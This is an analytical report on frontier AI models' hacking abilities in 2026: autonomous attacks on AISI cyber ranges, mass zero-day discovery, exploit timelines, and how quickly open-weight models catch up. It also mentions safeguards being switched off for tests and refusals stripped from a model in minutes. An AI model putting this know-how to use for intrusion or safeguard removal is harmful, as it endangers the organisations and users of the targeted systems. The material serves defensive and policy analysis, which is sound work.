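| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median is a better guide to the time and money an attack would normally take. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. These figures cover only the use of the model. A criminal would also need, for example, servers to attack from and a way around the model's safeguards.

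Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model took five hours to attack the network, while people took five months to build it. Some news coverage contrasted the two figures as if the model had done in hours what took people months, but they don't show how long human attackers would need.

The model could still fail sometimes, even though it solved 12 runs out of 12. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that. Even so, the result is much more consistent than the 3 and 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones. This network was also harder, significantly so according to AISI, which can't put a number on the difference.

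The models got in by doing what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. They guessed where the network might be weak, tested those guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. An attacker who can do this may be able to break into a network that is safe against known techniques. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, which is reserved for abilities such as carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

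### What Zero Energy left out

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, because OpenAI's usual protections against harmful hacking requests were switched off. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and extra checks on people who want broader access.

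The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it is hard to say whether a real company would be an easier or a harder target. At Tarnfield, an intruder could trick an employee or exploit a badly configured cloud account, and neither option existed in Zero Energy. But the intruder would also have more machines to search at Tarnfield, and could waste more time on the wrong ones.

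The models also had no internet access so, unlike a real attacker, they could not look up recently published flaws or download extra tools. In this respect the test was harder than a real attack.

But a setup error made the task easier by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

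Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that the models can break into a secure company from outside, but much better evidence that they can get through a hardened network once they have a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also gave models access at the start, so the error doesn't by itself undermine the comparison with them. However, the extra access may have opened a route that would not otherwise have existed.

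A foothold is also a realistic starting point for some attacks. In RAND's own tests, one AI model built on the progress another had made against the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up an intrusion may give the next attacker a similar head start.

The next version of Zero Energy will separate these two abilities. AISI plans to start some tests outside the network and others from an existing foothold. If a model succeeds from inside but fails from outside, its difficulty is breaking in. If it succeeds equally often from both starting points, the error in the first version made little difference.

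Despite these limits, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more. The range can no longer measure how much more, because both Astra models solved every completed run and now differ only in time and cost. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing. Less than eight months passed between its first report of a full solution to The Last Ones and its Zero Energy results. It has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it is not yet clear whether Claude Mythos Preview and its successors would do better or worse than the Astra models on the same network. AISI plans to test other developers' models.

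### Active defenders

The most important difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company is that Zero Energy had no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or cancel stolen passwords, though its automated controls could block some actions. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network.

Defenders could make a large difference, because an attack with many steps gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that the security team acts on in time. The team would then stop about 81% of attacks, even if the attacker made no technical mistakes.

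The NCSC judged in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges published in June, found that models could alter their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines, but still left warning signs when defences were present. The models also had trouble with long chains of steps inside a network, and their results varied widely from one run to the next.

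Both findings predate the Astra models' results on Zero Energy, where long chains were no longer an obstacle. The published results don't show whether the models have also become quieter. An agent that isn't penalised for setting off alarms has little reason to avoid them, so noisy behaviour on an undefended range may reflect the rules of the test more than the limits of the model.

If an attack on Tarnfield began at 6 p.m. and matched GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, it would end before 11:30 p.m. If it took the median time, it would end at about 9:25 the next morning. A company whose staff read alerts only during office hours could be too late in both cases. A team on duty all night would have hours to respond. An agent trying to stay hidden would probably take longer to finish the attack.

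RAND recommends that tests of hacking ability include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve every range of passive, vulnerable systems. In April AISI said it would develop ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time responses to incidents. Human defenders would make such tests more realistic but harder to compare, because teams react differently. Tests with automated defences are easier to repeat exactly, but the defences may miss things an experienced person would notice.

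## Flaws found in real software, and whether defenders fix them first

Since April 2026, AI models have found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other everyday software. They have also become much better at turning flaws into working attacks. So far defenders seem to have gained more from this than attackers. Microsoft published 4.7 times as many flaws in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but marked slightly fewer as exploited.

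### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. Suppose Tarnfield's remote login program has an error somewhere in a million lines of code. Finding the flaw means spotting the error and recognising that it affects security. To exploit it, an attacker then has to work out how to use the error to get in, and most attempts would do nothing or just crash the program. Modern software also has barriers that limit the damage from a single error, so attackers often have to combine several flaws.

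An attacker needs to be able to both find a flaw and exploit it. A defender can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, but a working exploit still helps because it proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is.

Finding flaws in real software is stronger evidence of hacking ability than solving puzzles. Unlike a puzzle, real software may contain no usable flaw, and skilled people may already have searched it for years. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found, and the program's maker can confirm the result. But the number of flaws found also depends on how much software people scan and how much they spend, so a rising count doesn't prove that models have improved.

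### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the company did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous uses. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

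Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including power, water and healthcare providers. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another had remained for 16 years in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

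Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It brought in six outside security firms to reproduce the model's findings and judge their severity. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and people had since checked. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

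By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the share of new flaws worth fixing is lower. Anthropic also reduced three of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports described the same flaws.

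At first, outsiders could check little of the evidence. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed that Anthropic's public list left out the only flaw in the original announcement with an official catalogue number. The November list includes that flaw and many others, so outsiders can now check much more of the evidence.

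### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend since early 2025 predicted for November, putting it about seven months ahead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

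Two of its tests show what the index measures. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in a browser component and scores how far the model gets towards running its own code there. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and checks whether it can use each one to crash the affected program. Both tests start from known flaws, so neither measures a model's ability to find them. CyberGym has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models.

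The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, partly because no public test of that skill is still hard enough. Serious flaws reported at 21 major organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a large increase in spending. If an older model finds one flaw for every $2,000 of scanning, raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million could increase the count from 50 to 500 even if the model did not improve.

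The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, had used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would have found. It's also possible that curl had few flaws left, in which case we can learn little from this result about Mythos Preview or the earlier models.

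Epoch thinks the practical gain in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity, which save time for the people who check the findings. The benefits may still depend on how well people direct the models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra on real systems

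Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives models a security goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others involve a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier.

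| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

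Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels are therefore only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for models, although neither model solved any Elite challenge.

During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor had missed. One could let an attacker run commands on servers that use a common database. Another let the model run its own code inside part of a popular browser. The testers had switched off a barrier that normally contains such attacks, so in ordinary use an attacker would also need a way past it to take over the whole browser. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the software makers.

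On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's average success rate and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. But it was barely better at avoiding detection, which suggests that defenders who watch their networks closely still have a good chance of noticing it.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model failed against fully hardened targets, which have especially strong protection.

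### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI went further and gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". A model meets this threshold if it can find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them, without human intervention, in many important real-world systems that are hardened against attack. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

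On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. By 1 September it had decided that the model did, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Earlier models had rated no higher than "High".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also discovered and used two zero-days.

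The more important evidence came from expert-led tests. The model broke through every barrier in a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are impressive, but the threshold requires success without human intervention in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't specify in its announcement how much the experts guided the model. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which also raises doubts. However, AISI's later Zero Energy results support the rating by the other route, complete attacks. OpenAI also had good reason to err on the side of caution, because a "Critical" rating requires stronger safeguards. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of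 testers.

### The exposure window

An exploit is useful only against systems that still have the flaw. The exposure window is the time from a working exploit to an installed patch:

$$W = \max(0,\ t_{\text{patch installed}} - t_{\text{exploit ready}})$$

Suppose the maker of Tarnfield's login program releases a patch on day 0, and Tarnfield installs it on day 30. An attacker compares the old and new versions, works out what the maker fixed and has an exploit by day 20. Tarnfield is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets the attacker finish on day 2, Tarnfield is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs the patch as quickly as before. Installing the patch on day 5 would cut the exposure to 3 days.

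Installing patches quickly isn't enough to protect against a zero-day. If the attacker has an exploit 7 days before the patch comes out, Tarnfield is exposed for at least a week, however quickly it installs the patch. Only the software's maker can shorten that week, by finding or fixing the flaw sooner.

Attackers were already getting faster before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation of a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates minus 7 days for 2025, so exploitation began a week before the patch on average. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited.

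The security company Rapid7 found a similar pace in the third quarter of 2026. Attackers who exploit a flaw usually start within days of its disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that high-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average. A company that installs patches once a month will often install them after attacks have begun.

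### Record numbers of patches

Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. It fixed more than 1,400 in its regular October update and 1,093 in November, according to *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft gives AI part of the credit for finding and fixing so many, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

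KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted all the flaws that Microsoft published in its own products between January and November, including those outside the regular monthly updates. Splitting the monthly figures at the end of June shows how recent the increase is:

| Period | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Exploited, 2025 | Exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
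| July–November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 23 | 21 |

Over the whole period, the share of flaws that Microsoft marked as exploited fell from one in 51 to one in 264. The number of exploited flaws has risen from 4 to 8 since July, but an increase at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. Attackers may yet exploit some of the newer flaws.

The number of flaws fixed in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has risen similarly. The Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) cites figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. Developers fixed about 500 flaws per release in versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Many of these flaws may be years old, so the newer versions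 aren't necessarily less secure. Martin reports that developers patched more than a thousand in October alone.

The Linux figures probably overstate the number of dangerous flaws. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that almost any fix that affects security can get its own entry in the public catalogue, and the kernel team published 432 entries in two days in July. But the wider increase also includes serious flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found that half of the flaws discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely.

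*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports on an analysis by Talos, the security research unit of the technology company Cisco. Across all software makers, the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. The share of flaws known to be exploited therefore fell, but the harm to victims depends on the number exploited, which rose.

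VulnCheck found that, as of July, attackers had used only 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping research more than exploitation for now. But the figure may be too low, because defenders publish the flaws they find with AI and attackers don't.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

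NCSC official Dave Chismon makes the strongest argument that attackers have the advantage. According to Martin, he argues that because defensive mistakes can do harm, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for the result. Attackers can let an agent keep trying without that delay.

A case from November shows how disruptive defence can be. After a researcher revealed more than 30 serious flaws in a tool that companies use to manage computers remotely, its maker took its hosted service offline and told customers to turn off their own servers. Customers lost the service even though, Greig reports, the maker had no evidence of a successful break-in, only of people scanning for the flaws.

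Chismon suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, importance to the business, predictability and reversibility. An AI system that summarises reports of new threats for a human analyst carries little risk, but one that can change the settings of every machine at Tarnfield could shut down the whole company.

His argument applies less to the companies that write software. They can scan a copy of a program, test a repair and discard the repair if it fails, before any customer sees it. They also usually have the source code, the readable form that programmers write. Someone attacking a commercial product often has only the finished program and must work backwards from it. Open-source developers don't have this advantage over attackers, because anyone can read their code.

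Early access adds to the defenders' lead. The partners in Project Glasswing could search their own software for months before attackers could openly buy a comparable model. Governments are also searching their own systems. According to Martin, a British pilot planned for four weeks grew into a wider search that found hundreds of possible security problems.

This lead is valuable only if defenders fix the flaws that attackers would have found. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in a program, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is:

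$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If defenders have fixed 99% of the flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes only once few flaws remain. In practice, similar models probably tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. Talos expects the surge in findings to level off once AI has worked through old code, though programmers will keep adding new code with new errors.

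Automated repair could help defenders fix flaws sooner. Businesses used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to check every report and make sure a repair doesn't break anything. The Tom's Hardware article *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes the kernel's maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

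Anthropic's figures show the same bottleneck. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, and as far as it knew maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%. The true number patched may be higher because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Not every report is correct, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. Still, maintainers can't keep up, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

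Machine-checked proofs of security could remove whole classes of flaws before anyone has to find them. Testing can cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and a computer can check each step.

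Proofs also give defenders the clear signal that Chismon says they usually lack, because the checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. An AI system can therefore keep trying until it succeeds, much as an attacker's agent can. But a proof covers only the code it describes and the properties that somebody wrote down. A proof that Tarnfield's login program handles every input safely would not stop an intruder with a stolen password.

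So far defenders appear to be ahead, at least where a large company maintains the software and can send updates directly to its users. Microsoft has fixed thousands more flaws without a clear increase in known exploitation. The evidence is much weaker for open-source projects that depend on volunteers and for organisations that install patches slowly. The available data also come from a period when few attackers had access to the strongest models without safeguards. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without protection against misuse.

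## How soon and how cheaply others get the same ability

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability 4 to 7 months after the best closed ones. In December, it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Defenders can treat the lag as warning time, because it indicates when anyone will be able to use an ability without safeguards.

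### Why publication is irreversible

The developer of a closed model controls the computers it runs on, so the developer can tighten the model's safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

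*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that an open-weight model's weights are a file that is expensive to produce but easy to copy and impossible to recall once released. Researchers at Palisade Research removed the trained refusals from a small Meta model in about five minutes, for less than a dollar.

Filters that check requests and answers are separate from a model's weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Many companies host open-weight models and charge for access. RUSI reviewed the documentation of five prominent hosts and found no mention of a compulsory filter on every request and answer. An attacker can therefore look for a host without filters and needs no special hardware. Running a model without a host is more expensive. Renting enough computing power to run Kimi K3, Moonshot's July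 model, costs roughly £31,000 to £34,000 a month.

Open weights also help defenders. Tarnfield could scan its code on its own machines without showing it to an AI developer, and no government order could cut off its access.

### AISI's estimates of the lag

AISI measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, then comparing each open model's release date with that of a closed model that did about as well. Its July comparison used its simulated networks and 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. The table shows the results for the short tasks and for The Last Ones.

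| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag on GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

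The lag was longer in 2025. In AISI's internal tests, it was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September of that year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a similar estimate from Epoch AI of six months to a year for AI ability in general.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because closed models have also been improving faster. If the time horizon of the best closed models doubles every T months, and open-weight models follow the same path L months later, the closed models' horizon is longer by a factor of:

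$$2^{L/T}$$

The midpoint of AISI's 2025 range for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is 8 months. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was also 8 months, so closed models were ahead by a factor of 2. With the midpoint of the July range, 5.5 months, and the later doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is about 2.3. Open-weight models were reaching each level after a shorter lag than before, but they were no closer in ability to the closed models of the day.

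### Kimi K3 in July

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

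The difference was largest at the most dangerous step, running the attacker's own code. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did it on 20 on average. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that succeeded even 7% of the time would fail on all 41 only about once in twenty tests.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, which suggests a lag of about five months. But no model had completed the attack before Claude Mythos Preview in April, so by that measure the lag was about three months. Which measure matters more depends on whether an attacker needs a method that usually works or one that works occasionally.

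CAISI also combines results from several tests into an overall hacking score. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only a few tests on it. Its overall score is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than they would for an ordinary user. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

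### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the Anthropic model on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up.

The easiest range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no login details, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that the designers exposed on purpose. The third range is Zero Energy, the hardened network where the designers planted no attack route.

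| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI concluded that neither model can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, which OpenAI's two Astra models had done on Zero Energy. These tests, like AISI's earlier ones, had no active defenders.

These numbers are too small to show that the two models are equally good. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The models' average progress is somewhat better evidence, because it uses every attempt. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

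Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI says the gap has "broadly held". The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag was more than six months. Moonshot also released Kimi's weights later than the model itself, and could still have restricted access until then.

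Moonshot's safeguards made no difference in AISI's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping.

AISI did not test the model on exploit development, which had been Kimi K3's main weakness in July. The December results show that an open-weight model has caught up with June's closed models at moving through a network, but they do not show whether it has caught up at turning newly found flaws into attacks.

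### Prices, scaffolds and distillation

Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. On short tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at their developers' listed prices. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds 3 times in 10 would still spend only about $140 per success.

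Better scaffolds can give an older or smaller model new abilities. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion). With the scaffold, the model found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a test program. Without the scaffold's hand-made parts, it found none that they could confirm by crashing the program.

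Those flaws were planted, but Riegler and colleagues describe a larger project that searched a real browser. Software automatically improved the scaffold around an open-weight model, and the system found ten zero-days, which the browser's maker confirmed. The search used 192 processors for a week, so it was not cheap. Since attackers can keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, a lag measured on release day may overstate how long others take to catch up.

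Access to closed models can spread too. For example, a customer with approved access could resell it, and the developer might see only an ordinary paying account. Anthropic's trouble in June separating foreign users from domestic ones suggests such resale would be hard to stop.

Another route is distillation, in which the developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers from scratch.

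The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of exploit development. It could do well on ordinary benchmarks without learning that skill. The test results fit this explanation but don't show how Moonshot trained the model. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of hacking skill to other models, as well as limiting direct misuse. But a developer can still train its own model to hack without Claude's answers, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

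### Does restricting access buy useful time?

Critics of restricted access argue that other models soon catch up. Within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. A guest commentary for RUSI describes Mythos as part of a class of models that will probably spread, which makes containing any single model much less useful. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, and thinks the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from hostile groups.

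Anthropic understood that the US order against it was a response to a method for getting around its safeguards. The company replied that the flaws found this way were simple and that other public models could find them without any such method. If so, the order did little to reduce hacking ability worldwide, while businesses and governments in allied countries lost tools they used for defence. Riegler and colleagues call limits on single models necessary but not sufficient, and want evaluators to test models together with their scaffolds.

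Supporters reply that even a few months are valuable if defenders use them. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's NCSC, said government teams were finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

The restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have delayed others from getting the same ability. Anthropic announced the model in April, and an open-weight model first completed The Last Ones in July. The weights of a model comparable to Mythos 5 followed in November. The delay was therefore about three to seven months, depending on how reliable an attack has to be. GPT-5.5 doesn't shorten that delay much, because its public version had safeguards.

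Those months were more useful to defenders who could fix flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed thousands in that time. But open-source maintainers are known to have patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or roughly 90 a month since April. At that rate, patching the rest could take about four years. A few more months of restricted access would do little for these projects without more people or better tools to make the repairs.

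### A timeline for defenders

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of ability on 1 June and the lag is five months. Unprotected access then begins on 1 November. By that date, someone has to find the flaws that the model could exploit, the software's maker has to fix them, and customers have to install the patches. The time left for searching, S, is:

$$S = L - F - I$$

Here L is the lag, F is the time the maker needs to fix a flaw, and I is the time customers take to install the patch. If the maker of Tarnfield's login program needs 60 days and Tarnfield needs 30, the deadlines are:

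| Lag | Unprotected access | Patch released by | Flaw found by | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 October | 1 September | 3 July | 32 days |
| 5 months | 1 November | 2 October | 3 August | 63 days |
| 7 months | 1 January | 2 December | 3 October | 124 days |

If the lag is four months instead of five, defenders lose about half of their search time, because fixing and installing still take 90 days. They can regain time by speeding up those steps. If Tarnfield installs the patch in 2 days instead of 30, a five-month lag leaves 91 days for searching.

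The deadline is less strict in practice, because attackers need time to find flaws with a new model and defenders can keep searching after its release. But only defenders with access to the closed model can start on 1 June. The others may have to wait for the open-weight version, which attackers get the same day they do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. In December, it advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies.

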